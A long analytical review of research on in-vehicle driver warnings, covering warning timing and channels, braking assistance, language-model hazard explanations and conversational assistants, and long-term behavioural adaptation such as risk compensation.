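At a junction, the timing of a message can matter much more than its wording. Yan, Xue and colleagues (2014), in *Driving-Simulator-Based Test on the Effectiveness of Auditory Red-Light Running...*, had 50 drivers approach green lights in a simulated city. At certain junctions, another car ran the red light and would hit them if they kept their speed. A voice warned them to be alert to the red-light runner 3 or 5 seconds before the potential collision, and half of the warnings also included the words "from right side". Each driver met every condition once.

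| Warning | Collisions in 50 drives |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| 3 seconds ahead, without direction | 12 |
| 3 seconds ahead, with direction | 17 |
| 5 seconds ahead, without direction | 3 |
| 5 seconds ahead, with direction | 1 |

There were 29 collisions in 100 drives with the later warnings and only 4 with the earlier ones. Drivers who braked did so about 1.4 seconds after the warning began, whatever its timing and wording. With 3 seconds' notice, that left them only 1.6 seconds to slow down.

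Yan and colleagues argue that naming the direction helps when drivers have time to process it and hurts when they don't. This is plausible because speech is slow. At a normal English rate of about 150 words a minute, the longer warning would last 3.6 seconds and end after the crash, though the drivers, at a Beijing university, presumably heard it in Chinese. But the difference between 12 and 17 collisions could be due to chance. The other car also always came from the right, so drivers who had met it once or twice had little to learn from hearing the direction.

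Five seconds' notice is hard to achieve on a real road. The red-light runner was travelling at 60 km/h, so it was 83 m away 5 seconds before the collision. At that distance the driver could still stop with gentle braking of about 1.7 m/s², and the system cannot reliably predict whether they will. Every warning in the experiment was correct, but a real system could hardly be that accurate so early.

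The warning can also come from the roadside. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Research on the effectiveness of a intersection risk warning system*, simulated junctions without traffic lights on mountain roads in southwestern China, where a sign flashed when a detector picked up a vehicle on the side road. Results from 38 drivers showed that the number who slowed down rose by 65%, 24% and 63% at the three junctions when the sign was present, though only ten drivers provided usable data at the third. A sign like this can warn every driver, including those in old cars, but only at junctions where someone has paid to install one.

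Zhou and colleagues also cite two studies of rural junctions in which signs showing a speed of 70 or 80 km/h slowed drivers more than signs telling them to slow down. This can be reconciled with Picco and colleagues' result, because the numbers on the signs gave drivers a target, and a speed limit also has the force of law. The numbers in the simulator only showed drivers what they were already doing. The most useful advice may therefore be specific, such as "50 here" instead of "slow down".

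### Sound, speech, vibration and light

The same message can reach the driver in several ways, each with its own weaknesses.

| Channel | Works if the driver is looking down? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tone or beep | Yes | Annoys drivers, who also have to learn what it means |
| Speech | Yes | Takes about 0.4 seconds per word |
| Vibration | Yes | Rough roads and thick clothing can mask it |
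| Light near the windscreen | Sometimes, in side vision | Drivers can miss it or misread it |
| Head-up display | Rarely | Competes with the road for attention |

Matsuoka, Nojiri and colleagues, in *Novel Interfaces That Enhance a Driver's Ability to Perceive Forward Collision Risks*, tested several of these channels on 17 drivers in a Honda simulator. The participants drove 30 m behind another car at 72 km/h while searching for shapes on a touchscreen. The car in front then braked unexpectedly. In the baseline condition, an amber shape flashed twice on a head-up display when time to collision fell below 1.8 seconds. By calculation, this was about 2.5 seconds after the car in front began to brake.

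The other four conditions each added a different signal that started earlier and grew stronger as the danger increased. The signals were a red rectangle on the instrument panel, a recording of road and engine noise, a tightening seatbelt and a pulsing seat. Compared with the baseline condition, drivers braked about 1.3 seconds sooner with the red rectangle, 1.2 with the belt or the seat, and 0.7 with the noise.

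Much of that gain must come from the earlier start, so the experiment can't show that a red rectangle works better than a head-up display. The four new signals can be compared fairly with one another, and only the noise was clearly worse than the rest. It imitated an approaching car, so drivers may have mistaken it for ordinary traffic, and a sharp beep might have worked better.

The same drivers also drove behind a slower car while imagining that they were late for a flight. Among the nine who normally followed closely, only one of the four signals, the pulsing seat, increased headway by a statistically significant amount, and the evidence for that was borderline. No signal in this scenario both clearly improved safety and was well accepted. When drivers were distracted, by contrast, they rated the red rectangle as both useful and pleasant. As with speeding, signals seem to help drivers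 who haven't noticed a danger more than those who knowingly take the risk.

Sound can also show where a danger is. In *Spatial Sound Assistance System for 360 Degree Hazard Awareness and Safe Driving*, Maruyama and Sakamoto used speakers in the seat to make a sound seem to come from the hazard. They tested 48 drivers in a simulator, with either plain beeps or sounds imitating a car, motorcycle, bicycle or pedestrian. Of the hazards in front, 6.9% ended in a collision with directional beeps and 11.1% without sound, but the difference wasn't significant.

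Drivers looked at a hazard in front sooner with any sound than with none. The median time was 3.5 seconds without sound, 2.3 seconds with directional beeps and 1.5 seconds with beeps from a single speaker on the dashboard. The directional beeps were no faster than the ordinary ones, perhaps because people easily confuse sounds in front of them with sounds behind. Sounds that imitated the hazard, such as a realistic bicycle noise, did worse than the beeps. They carry more information, but drivers need time to recognise them.

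Speech carries even more information and has the same problem. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study of red-light runners in which 16% of drivers collided after a beep and 26% after a spoken message. They also cite an experiment in which drivers braked better after a vibration than after a sound or a light, but other researchers consider vibration weaker than sound because drivers may not feel it.

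Speech would suit early notices, when there is time for a sentence, and a beep or vibration would suit emergencies. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 33 m during a six-word sentence. That is acceptable ten seconds before a hazard, but in the example of the pedestrian 35 m ahead, it is nearly the whole distance. Language models can compose sentences to fit the scene, but they can't make them much quicker to hear.

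Light and sound can also work together. Seven of the 12 drivers didn't remember hearing Renault's soft chime at the bend, but eye tracking showed that it had drawn their eyes to the icon. A head-up display can make the chime unnecessary when the driver is looking ahead, since the icon is already in view. Larger records, such as insurance claims for cars with head-up displays, are needed to tell whether that prevents crashes.

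### Pointing to the hazard or to the free lane

A spoken warning of "left" could mean that the danger is on the left or that the driver should steer left. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (Arabian, Goodridge and Merat, 2025) compared the two meanings with 48 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The simulated car was steering itself at 60 mph (97 km/h) in the middle of three lanes. The screens went grey for about four seconds. When the picture returned, the automation had switched off, a stationary vehicle was 3 seconds ahead and a lorry blocked one of the neighbouring lanes.

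Drivers heard "left" or "right" in one ear, or "look" in both, just before the picture returned or as it did. The direction always pointed to the free lane in one drive and to the lorry in the other. Drivers knew which meaning applied and had practised with it.

| Warning | Time to first steering | First steering in the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the free lane | 0.51 s | 94% |
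| Direction of the hazard | 0.55 s | 95% |
| "Look" | 0.93 s | 86% |

Naming either direction saved about 0.4 seconds compared with "look", or 11 m of travel at that speed. Drivers also swerved less sharply. Pointing to the free lane rather than the hazard saved only 0.04 seconds, or about 1 m, and drivers steered no more accurately or smoothly. They found it slightly less demanding, probably because they could simply steer in the direction named.

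The spoken warning began 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 seconds before the picture returned, and the earlier it began, the greater the advantage of naming a direction. Arabian and colleagues explain this with a known effect in which sight dominates hearing when the two arrive together. They suggest that a car combining a spoken direction with a light could delay the light briefly. But this would also delay the light for anyone who hadn't heard the voice, and the experiment delayed the view of the road, not a warning light.

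Earlier studies disagree about whether a warning should point to the hazard or tell the driver which way to steer. In one that used videos, people responded faster to warnings that pointed to the hazard, and another found no difference. Because the difference in speed is so small, the consequences of a mistake seem more important. The car only has to detect a hazard to point to it, but to recommend a lane it must also establish that the lane is empty. If it has missed a motorcycle there, a driver who follows the advice will steer into it. The word "left" on its own is also risky for a driver who hasn't practised with the system, because they could misinterpret it and steer towards the hazard. A phrase such as "steer left" would remove the ambiguity but take another 0.4 seconds.

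### Braking help and the sense of control

Some systems go beyond advice and gently slow the car. Saito, Yoshimi and colleagues, in *Effects of a Driver Assistance System with Foresighted Deceleration Control*, tested this on public roads near Tokyo with 108 older and younger drivers. The drivers approached junctions where walls and fences blocked the view. One group had no help. A second group got a sound and an icon on a head-up display 7.5 seconds before the junction, then a "slow down" symbol at 5 seconds. For a third group, the car also braked to about 8 km/h.

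The researchers took that speed from professional driving instructors, who had averaged 8.4 km/h at one such junction. At that speed, a car that responds in 0.6 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in about 1.8 m. Saito and colleagues report that the intervention's slower approach gave drivers time to look into the blind spots and made them warier of what might be there.

Drivers might still resent it, as Picco and colleagues' participants resented advice. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) studied how braking help affects drivers' sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions control the car. Nineteen young men drove a simulated car at about 60 km/h. Another car overtook, cut in 30 m ahead and abruptly slowed down. In half of the 40 trials, the participant's car began braking automatically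 0.1 seconds later. Drivers without help took about 0.7 seconds to start braking, so automatic braking started roughly 10 m earlier.

After each trial, drivers rated how much control they felt over their speed. The ratings averaged above 5 out of 7 in every condition, and the help made no measurable difference to them. Drivers thought they had driven better with the help, and they did hold a steadier speed in the seconds after the emergency, but they were no better at keeping a constant distance. Nobody crashed in either condition.

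An earlier experiment by the same group found that automation considerably reduced the sense of control. Wen and colleagues attribute the new result to shared intention, since the drivers were about to brake anyway and the car just did it sooner. But the researchers hadn't told the drivers that the car would help, and many probably took its braking for their own. Drivers who know that their car can brake for them might feel differently. Not knowing also carries some danger, because people who credit themselves with the car's reactions may overestimate how late they can brake without it.

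Drivers are also least likely to share the system's intention when they are hardest to persuade. Speed control that feels natural when a car cuts in, because the driver also wants to slow down, could feel like interference to someone speeding on purpose on an open road.

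## Language models that point out or explain hazards

Someone watching a pedestrian standing on the pavement might expect them to cross, perhaps because a friend is waving from the other side, but time to collision does not capture that danger. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on huge amounts of text that describes situations like this. Engineers hope to use them to judge what road users intend, especially in scenes too unusual for a formula, and to describe the danger in words.

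Maruyama and colleagues tested spoken notices that covered only places where the researchers had already identified a risk. In principle, a language model could write such a notice for any street.

### How Visionary Co-Driver works

Xiang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary Co-Driver*, describe a system that uses a language model to pick out risky pedestrians and marks them on a head-up display. It works in five steps:

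1. Detection and tracking. Software finds pedestrians and vehicles in dashcam video and gives each one a number that stays the same from frame to frame. Changes in position between frames give a rough speed, either slow or fast.
2. Location. Other models separate the road from the pavement and estimate how far away everything in the picture is.
3. Description. The software turns these measurements into text. For each pedestrian, the text gives the surface they are on, their distance, their speed and which of six areas of the picture they are in.
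4. Verdict. The text goes to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, along with instructions and worked examples. The model explains any risks and labels each pedestrian safe or risky. In one worked example, a pedestrian who hurries off the pavement within 5 m of the car is risky, and one who stands still far away is safe.
5. Display. Yellow corners frame each risky pedestrian, and an arc at the edge of the driver's view points towards them. Once an eye tracker finds that the driver has looked, the arc disappears and the frame shrinks to a small triangle.

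The last step is a sensible compromise between repeating a warning and withholding it, because a small mark remains in case the driver looked at the pedestrian without noticing them.

The text description is a weaker part of the design. Xiang and colleagues mention phone use, children and pets among the things that make people near the road hard to predict, but the description includes none of them, so GPT-3.5 can't apply what it has learned about children and balls. The categories for surface, distance, speed and position allow only 144 combinations at any one moment, so engineers could probably write rules by hand that give similar verdicts.

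The distance categories are also too short for normal town speeds. Anyone more than 15 m away counts as far or very far, and a car at 50 km/h covers 15 m in 1.1 seconds. The pedestrian 35 m ahead in the first section's example would count as far or very far, although the driver has to react at once.

### The test with video clips

Xiang and colleagues recruited 41 drivers and analysed data from 36, because the eye tracker malfunctioned for the others. Participants sat in a simulator cockpit and watched five dashcam clips with each of three displays. At a chosen moment the screen went blank, and they answered questions about the risks in the scene.

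| Display | Accuracy for pedestrians | Accuracy for all objects | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, time and directions only | 0.55 | 0.60 | 10.19 |
| The same, with red triangles on threatening vehicles | 0.60 | 0.61 | 6.14 |
| Visionary Co-Driver | 0.67 | 0.61 | 9.86 |

The differences in pedestrian recognition were statistically significant (p = 0.01). Vehicle recognition did not change, so the yellow marks don't seem to have drawn attention away from traffic. But some of the gain for pedestrians may be chance, since pedestrian recognition scores were also higher with the display that marked only vehicles than with the basic one.

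The experiment also can't show that the language model contributed anything. Participants may simply have remembered the people framed in yellow. Separating the two effects would have required a fourth display that framed pedestrians by a simple rule, such as everyone within 15 m.

Xiang and colleagues report that the choice of display had no significant effect on workload, but their test gives p = 0.02, which most researchers would call significant. The difference seems to come from the vehicle-alert display, which scored much lower than the other two. Visionary Co-Driver was about as demanding as the basic display, although the researchers had predicted it would be less demanding.

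The participants were 21.6 years old on average, with 1.7 years of driving experience, and drove only about 400 km a year. Such drivers would probably benefit more than experienced drivers from having pedestrians pointed out. The participants didn't have to brake or steer a real car, so the study measured recognition rather than driving.

### Missed pedestrians and delay

The detector found only 57.5% of the labelled pedestrians in a set of test recordings. Xiang and colleagues explain that many of the missed pedestrians were far away and fairly safe, and that bad weather caused other misses. One experienced driver who checked 100 images judged the software accurate for 97% of roads but only 54.8% of pavements. The pavement errors matter because the software's assessment of a pedestrian depends partly on whether they are standing on the road or the pavement.

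Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and would probably reason better about the same text, but they still couldn't warn about a pedestrian missing from it. A model that processes the video directly might avoid some of these errors, but it would need its own tests.

Two experienced drivers rated the system's verdicts on 50 clips, using a scale from 1 (extremely cautious) to 7 (extremely aggressive). The average was 3.07, which is slightly cautious. But opposite errors can cancel out in an average, so a system that flagged harmless people in one clip and overlooked a dangerous situation in the next could get the same score.

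The first version took 16.8 seconds to process a two-second clip, mostly because of the model that estimated distances. At 50 km/h, a car travels 233 m in that time. Xiang and colleagues estimate that newer components would cut the delay to 2.29 seconds, although the component times they list add up to 1.99 seconds. They argue that 2.29 seconds is fast enough, because collision warnings typically use thresholds of 1.5 to 4 seconds.

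That holds only near the top of the range. If a danger is 4 seconds away when the analysis starts, the mark appears with 1.7 seconds left. For the pedestrian 35 m ahead, it would appear with about 0.2 seconds left. A system this slow could warn the driver in time about someone who has been waiting at the kerb for a while, but not about someone who suddenly steps out.

### Warnings written for the moment

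A language model can also write the warning itself. Inoshita (2026), in *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion*, tested this with short recordings of drivers and the traffic around them. Recognition software labels four things: the traffic, the car's manoeuvre, the driver's emotion and the driver's behaviour. Each label has a risk value between 0 and 1, which the system multiplies by the software's confidence in the label. It then combines the four results:

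risk = 0.20 × traffic + 0.20 × manoeuvre + 0.35 × emotion + 0.25 × behaviour

Suppose a weary driver (0.8) is making a phone call (0.8) while changing lanes (0.6) in a traffic jam (0.6). If the software is certain of all four labels, the risk is 0.72, which is above the 0.6 threshold for high risk. The language model receives the labels, the score and a record of recent behaviour, and writes a message of up to 15 words.

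The weights can give strange results. A weary driver who is dozing off (1.0) while moving forward (0.2) in smooth traffic (0.1) scores only 0.59, which the system treats as medium risk. Most people would want a stronger warning for the sleeping driver than for the driver on the phone.

Inoshita compared five language models with a simple system that picked at random from three fixed messages for each risk level. Written rules and another language model, GPT-5, scored the messages for qualities such as brevity, tone and fit to the situation. These are the results when the system had the correct labels:

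| Source of the message | Overall score (0 to 1) | Fit to the situation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | 0.795 | 0.669 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.790 | 0.673 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.774 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.763 | 0.590 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.685 | 0.545 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.653 | 0.516 |

The fixed messages had the highest overall score, and only two of the five models beat them on fit, one by a tiny margin. Inoshita argues that the fixed messages did well overall because they were short, and that a language model's top score for fit shows why such models are needed. The first point is fair. Deliberately irrelevant sentences scored 0.677 overall, higher than GPT-5-mini's messages, so the overall score is a poor guide to usefulness. The second point is weaker, because the fixed messages were chosen at random from three stock phrases and still suited the situation better than most of the models'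 messages did.

Mistakes about the driver's emotion changed the messages most. When the software misidentified the emotion, GPT-5-mini changed its stated tone or risk level in more than half of cases. If the software classifies weariness as anger, for example, a tired driver may get advice to calm down rather than to rest.

No drivers read or heard any of the messages, and only 13 of the 213 situations were high-risk. Inoshita says testing with human drivers is the most urgent next step.

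### Comments on other people's driving

*Vision-Language Assistant for Emotional Reactions to Risky Driving* (Choi, Lee and Tu, 2026) presents the Keep Yelling Assistant, which is meant to react as a passenger might when another driver suddenly cuts in. It estimates the other car's distance, relative speed and time headway from dashcam video. A language model then writes a remark in a style the driver has chosen, such as neutral, angry, humorous or analytical.

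The study used 20 dashcam videos from YouTube and surveyed 108 people about the remarks. The humorous style was the most popular (48%), and one popular joke began, "Whoa, guess he thought this was GTA and lanes were optional." The analytical style followed at 42%, and only 19% liked intense anger.

Choi and colleagues give ChatGPT-4o the highest score of the four models, 4.29 out of 5. They calculated each model's score from participants' average rating across all four models, 3.49, and how often people had preferred that model's remarks. The 4.29 is therefore not an average of ratings for ChatGPT-4o.

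The survey measured what people liked, not how they drove. A remark about a cut-in comes after the event, so it can't serve as a warning. Choi and colleagues hope such remarks will reduce stress and keep drivers from retaliating, which is plausible but would need a test on the road. The most popular analytical remark is 27 words long and would take about 11 seconds to say, while in the risky moments of the videos, the driver's car was on average 1.8 seconds behind the other car's position.

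### Invented details, false confidence and late answers

The same analytical remark shows how a language model can mislead a driver. According to the remark, the other car changed lanes "without signaling", but the inputs Choi and colleagues describe don't include indicators, so this detail is probably made up. The remark also gives a speed difference of over 25 km/h, although the researchers warn that their speed estimates are uncalibrated (one reached 168 km/h). It ends, "We'll slow down and maintain a 50-meter safe distance." The system cannot control the car, and a driver who believed that sentence might not brake.

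Language models can invent output, which researchers call hallucination. An invented hazard is a false alarm, but drivers may find it harder to recognise than a false beep because it comes with a reason. In Lees and Lee's experiment, drivers kept trusting a system when they could see what had set off its alarms. Drivers might trust a fluent but false explanation in the same way, at least until they check the road. False reassurance would be worse, because a driver told that the road is clear may not check at all.

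These errors are harder to spot when a model states a guess as confidently as a measurement. Asking the model to assess itself may not help much. Inoshita had each of five models label the tone of its own message as gentle, warning or urgent, then compared the labels with GPT-5's. For four of the models, agreement was close to chance. Tone isn't the same as certainty, but a model that can't reliably label the urgency of its own message is unlikely to assess the message's accuracy reliably.

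*DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) lists 129 technical, business, societal and ethical risks of driving assistants built on language models. These include unsupported claims, false certainty in unusual cases, answers that are too complex, slow responses and systems that silently stop responding. The list also covers legal advice that is correct in one country but wrong in another, such as whether a driver may overtake on the right. Some entries, such as misleading marketing, have little to do with what happens in the car.

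For each risk, the researchers wrote one request that an assistant should refuse or redirect, then tested the requests on six older models. Claude 3 Haiku refused 40% to 86% of them, depending on the type of risk, while Mistral Small refused 10% to 19%. These percentages are rough. The figures for societal risks are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that group may have had as few as seven requests. The test measured only refusals, not how often an assistant invents a hazard or answers too late.

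Xiang and colleagues propose three checks on a language model's verdicts, none of which they have tested:

- Compare the verdict with the pedestrian's distance and movement. If the model flags a distant person who isn't moving towards the road, downgrade the alert.
- Compare it with verdicts on neighbouring frames, and ignore a sudden change when the pedestrian's position and path haven't changed.
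- Suppress the alert when the model's confidence is low.

The first check would catch many invented hazards, but it could also remove the warnings that justify using a language model. A child standing still and looking at a ball in the road isn't moving towards it yet. If the system waits for movement, ordinary path prediction can give many of the same warnings faster. A better version might check only that the facts in the message are true (that there is a child and a ball) and let the model judge what could happen next.

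To deal with late answers, the system could delete any message about a place the car has already passed and leave urgent hazards to conventional collision warnings. Running a small model in the car would avoid the delay of a mobile connection and keep the system working where there is no signal. Inoshita's results give some support for using a small model, since the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) scored higher than GPT-5-mini, which ran over the internet.

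### Talking to Gemini Live on the road

Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Volkswagen and other carmakers are already adding language models to their voice assistants, according to Kumar and colleagues. When an assistant explains a hazard and answers questions about it, the conversation can itself distract the driver.

In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) measured how much talking to an assistant distracted drivers on public roads in Maryland. They recruited 32 people, excluded six and aimed for a final group of 24. The drivers talked to Gemini Live, Google's conversational voice assistant, about subjects of their choice. In some trials they asked a single question, and in others they kept the conversation going.

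A device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every 3 to 5 seconds, and the driver had to press a switch on one finger within 2.5 seconds. People generally miss more of these signals when a task takes more of their attention. For comparison, the drivers also followed an on-screen map without talking, made hands-free phone calls, and did a hard memory task in which they checked sums while memorising words. The map stayed on during all the tasks.

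| Task | Signals missed | Average glance at the screen | Average look at the road between glances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the map only | 29% | 0.58 s | 10.8 s |
| Hands-free call | 43% | 0.60 s | 9.8 s |
| Gemini, single question | 45% | 0.70 s | 3.9 s |
| Gemini, longer conversation | 43% | 0.63 s | 7.4 s |
| Memory task | 52% | 0.48 s | 19.1 s |

Talking to Gemini was about as demanding as a phone call, and both were clearly more demanding than following the map. Drivers missed significantly fewer signals during longer conversations than during the memory task, but for single questions the difference could be due to chance. Drivers did not miss more signals as a conversation went on, at least up to 14 exchanges or six minutes.

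The average glance at the screen was well under the two-second limit in American guidelines. Between glances, however, drivers asking single questions looked at the road for an average of 3.9 seconds, less than the 6 seconds that Monk and colleagues treat as long enough to rebuild awareness of the road. Drivers had to tap the screen twice to start Gemini, and the taps take up a larger share of a short exchange than of a long one.

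Monk and colleagues conclude that their findings support the safe use of such assistants in cars. They reason that Gemini is no more demanding than a hands-free call, and that large studies of everyday driving have found no increase in crashes or near-crashes during such calls.

Google had an interest in that conclusion. It paid for the study, helped plan it and helped decide to submit it for publication. Two of the five authors work for Google and the other three for Exponent, an American consultancy. According to Exponent, the test used a version of Gemini designed to encourage long conversations, which makes it a tougher test than one with a terse assistant.

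The roads were fairly quiet, with speed limits of up to 45 mph (72 km/h), and the researchers left out trials in unusually difficult traffic. When a learner driver ahead stopped abruptly, the experimenter paused the tasks. This was right for safety, but it means the study can't show how well a driver handles an emergency during a conversation. On the other hand, the participants had to talk when the experimenter told them to, whereas ordinary drivers can wait for a red light.

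### Evidence that conversation distracts drivers

Earlier research with similar measurements reached a much less reassuring conclusion. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, tested voice systems in ten cars from the 2015 model year. It rated mental workload on a scale where 1 meant just driving and 5 meant the same kind of memory task Monk and colleagues used. The systems scored between 2.37 and 4.58, which the foundation called moderate to high distraction. *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) appears to report the same research, with 257 drivers and an average score of 3.34.

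On the same scale, Gemini would score about 3.4 in longer conversations, where the miss rate was about 60% of the way from the map-following rate to the memory-task rate. This conversion is approximate, partly because following a map is not the same as just driving. But it suggests that Gemini was about as demanding as the average system in the older study, and that the researchers disagree mainly about whether this much distraction is acceptable.

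Distraction can also continue after the driver stops talking. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that in the AAA research distraction lasted up to 27 seconds after a task with the worst systems and more than 15 seconds with the best. At the study's speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h), a car covers about 300 m in 27 seconds. Monk and colleagues reported no comparable measurement for Gemini. The older systems may have been more frustrating to use, so these figures may not apply to a modern assistant.

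Drivers can be cognitively distracted even when they only glance briefly at the screen. *Cognitive distraction*, a blog post by the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes simulator studies in which distracted drivers failed to respond to critical events they were looking straight at. It adds that a conversation distracts more when it requires more deliberate thought, whether the other speaker is a passenger, a caller or a chatbot. By that reasoning, asking Gemini for a song should be much safer than asking it to help plan a budget.

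Talking may also delay the eye movements that drivers rely on to inspect a scene, as it did in an experiment described in Fujita Health University's *How Talking Slows Eye Movements Behind the Wheel*. The results appeared in the journal *PLOS ONE* in October 2025, according to Work Truck, another trade magazine. Slower eye movements could delay everything that follows, including recognising the hazard and braking.

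It is less clear whether these effects cause crashes. *Distracted driving*, an overview by the American insurance institute IIHS, says studies have consistently linked texting and other handling of a phone to greater risk, but the evidence on talking is mixed. Monk and colleagues suggest that drivers compensate for the distraction by slowing down, leaving a larger gap or pausing the conversation when the road gets difficult.

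If pausing the conversation helps keep phone calls safe while driving, an assistant shouldn't make it hard for the driver to pause, for example by talking through a busy junction or asking a question just before it. A car could use its sensors to silence the assistant in heavy traffic.

Inoshita cites a 2026 study by Cockram and colleagues in which talking to a language model kept drivers alert during monotonous trips in partly automated cars. Such conversation could therefore help a sleepy driver on an empty motorway, but it could also distract an alert driver in town.

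## How driving changes over weeks and months of use

A simulator experiment usually tests drivers on a system they have only just met. People who own a car hear the same alerts for years, and may gradually come to drive differently even when the car is silent. Behavioural adaptation is a lasting change in how people drive because a system is present, for better or worse. (Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Interaction-aware Lane-Changing Early Warning System in Congested Traffic* (2025) applies it to unintended changes, such as harsher braking.)

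### Learning and risk compensation

Assistance systems may teach drivers safer habits by giving them feedback that ordinary driving rarely provides. Someone who follows 0.6 seconds behind the car ahead will almost always avoid a crash, and every safe trip makes the habit seem more reasonable. An alert warns the driver that the gap is too short even when nothing goes wrong. After enough alerts, the driver may start leaving a larger gap without a reminder.

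The opposite argument is that people who feel safer take more risks, which psychologists call risk compensation. A driver who relies on a beep to warn that the car ahead is slowing may follow more closely or look away for longer. According to some stronger theories, drivers try to keep something constant, such as how risky or difficult driving feels. If they succeeded completely, they would cancel out the benefit of any device that made driving feel easier.

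*Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (2020) describes a system that helped drivers stay in their lane through forces they could feel. Drivers responded by speeding, which cancelled the safety benefit the system had at a fixed speed. When the researchers weakened the help above the speed limit, drivers settled at around the limit, so whether drivers offset a system's safety benefit depends partly on its design.

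How driving changes also depends on what drivers notice, since they can't take advantage of a safety gain they are unaware of. The same driver can learn from one alert and grow careless because of another, so a study that measures only the average effect may find no change.

### A study of 195,743 cars

The largest study of these changes, *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings* (Yang, Agarwal and Konana, 2025), compares two kinds of warning using driving data that a large carmaker collected from its customers' cars. The sample was 195,743 vehicles sold in 2018 and 2019, according to *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, an article from Agarwal's business school, Texas McCombs.

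One group of cars had only blind spot detection, which shows a light when another vehicle is coming alongside. A second group had lane departure and forward collision warnings, which require the driver to act immediately. The third group had none of these features and served as the comparison.

| Compared with cars without the features | Blind spot detection | Lane departure and forward collision warnings |
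|---|---|---|
| Hard braking events per day | 6.76% fewer | 5.65% more |
| Speeding events per day | 9.34% fewer | 5.34% more |
| Further change in speeding with each month of use | 0.40% less | 0.32% more |

A driver who normally brakes hard once a day would do so about two fewer times a month with blind spot detection, and just under two more times a month with the urgent warnings. The small monthly changes in speeding would add up over a year to nearly 5% less speeding in one group and nearly 4% more in the other.

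Yang and colleagues explain the difference with a theory that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. An urgent warning triggers fast thinking. The driver brakes or steers, learns nothing, and comes to feel that the car will step in when needed. A blind spot light gives the driver time to reflect on what nearly happened and adjust. Agarwal suggests that cars could repeat a lane warning after the driver has corrected the steering, to encourage reflection. That would mean more alerts, and lane warnings already annoy many drivers.

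The researchers tested their explanation by comparing men with women. Based on earlier research, they expected women to be slower to take extra risks after urgent warnings and quicker to learn from informative ones, according to the New Atlas technology news report *Your car's 'safety' bleeps may actually degrade safe driving*. The data matched both predictions. This gives the theory some support, but men and women also differ in where and how much they drive, which might also explain the results.

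The effect on crashes seems modest. Yang and colleagues estimate that blind spot detection lowers the collision rate by 2.17% through less hard braking and by 3.14% through less speeding. With the urgent warnings, the changes in braking and speeding reduce the collision benefit by 1.71% and 1.66% respectively. New Atlas reports that both packages still prevented collisions overall.

### Other explanations for the difference

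The features weren't randomly assigned, so buyers of different packages may have differed from the start. People who pay for collision warnings may drive more on motorways, or may already know that they tend to follow too closely. Yang and colleagues adjusted for characteristics of the cars and their drivers, but these can't capture every reason someone chooses a particular package. A fixed difference between buyers wouldn't grow over time, so the monthly changes are evidence against this explanation, but they are too small to rule it out.

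The blind spot result is somewhat suspicious. It isn't obvious why a light that warns of a car alongside should reduce speeding more than it reduces hard braking, though it could well teach drivers to change lanes more carefully. Perhaps drivers who become wary of changing lanes also overtake less, or perhaps people who buy blind spot detection on its own are more cautious to begin with.

The study also can't separate the effects of lane departure and forward collision warnings, because American buyers almost always got the two together. Lane warnings go off far more often, and if they caused most of the change, it would be wrong to blame collision warnings for it.

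Hard braking is also an ambiguous measure, because collision warnings are meant to prompt it. The study counted any deceleration of more than 6 mph per second (2.7 m/s²), which is much gentler than an emergency stop. In *Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Banerjee and Jeihani, 2021), 93 people drove a simulator that warned of collisions, and slowed by an average of 15 mph after the warning. Anyone who slowed by that much in less than 2.5 seconds would have averaged more than 6 mph per second. Some of the extra events in the carmaker's data could therefore be drivers responding to warnings. If the cars also had automatic emergency braking, others could be the car braking by itself.

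*Analyzing Residential Speeding Using Connected Vehicle Data* (2026) cites a study of nearly 4,000 fleet vehicles in New York City in which hard braking and similar measures correlated moderately with collision rates. But a measure that ranks drivers well can still mislead when a new device changes why they brake.

The speeding result is harder to dismiss, since collision warnings don't prompt drivers to go faster. Yang and colleagues counted a car as speeding when it was more than one standard deviation above the average speed on that stretch of road, whether or not it broke the speed limit. The increase in speeding of about 5% is the study's best evidence of risk compensation.

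The data may also make blind spot detection look better than it is, because speed and braking records don't show whether drivers check over their shoulder. Business Fleet, a trade magazine, describes a 2018 study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that found signs that drivers relied on blind spot monitoring so much that they changed lanes without looking.

### Warnings about accident hotspots

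A field test in Switzerland assigned drivers to groups at random, so the groups did not depend on who chose to buy which system. Ryder, Gahr and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing traffic accidents with in-vehicle decision support systems*, began with Swiss police records of more than 266,000 accidents from 2011 to 2015. Their software found 1,608 hotspots, defined as places where at least ten accidents had happened within 15 m of one another.

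A smartphone in the car displayed a silent warning up to 15 seconds before the driver reached an accident hotspot. If more than half of the accidents there had involved cyclists, for example, the sign showed cyclists. If the accidents had no common feature, it showed a general danger sign. Under Yang and colleagues' theory, this was a calm warning that left plenty of time to think.

The participants were 57 male professional drivers from the same company who drove similar cars. Thirty got the warnings and 27 didn't. They drove over 170,000 km in four weeks and passed hotspots 24,419 times. On each pass, the researchers recorded whether the driver braked at more than 2 m/s². They hoped that warned drivers would plan ahead and so brake that hard less often.

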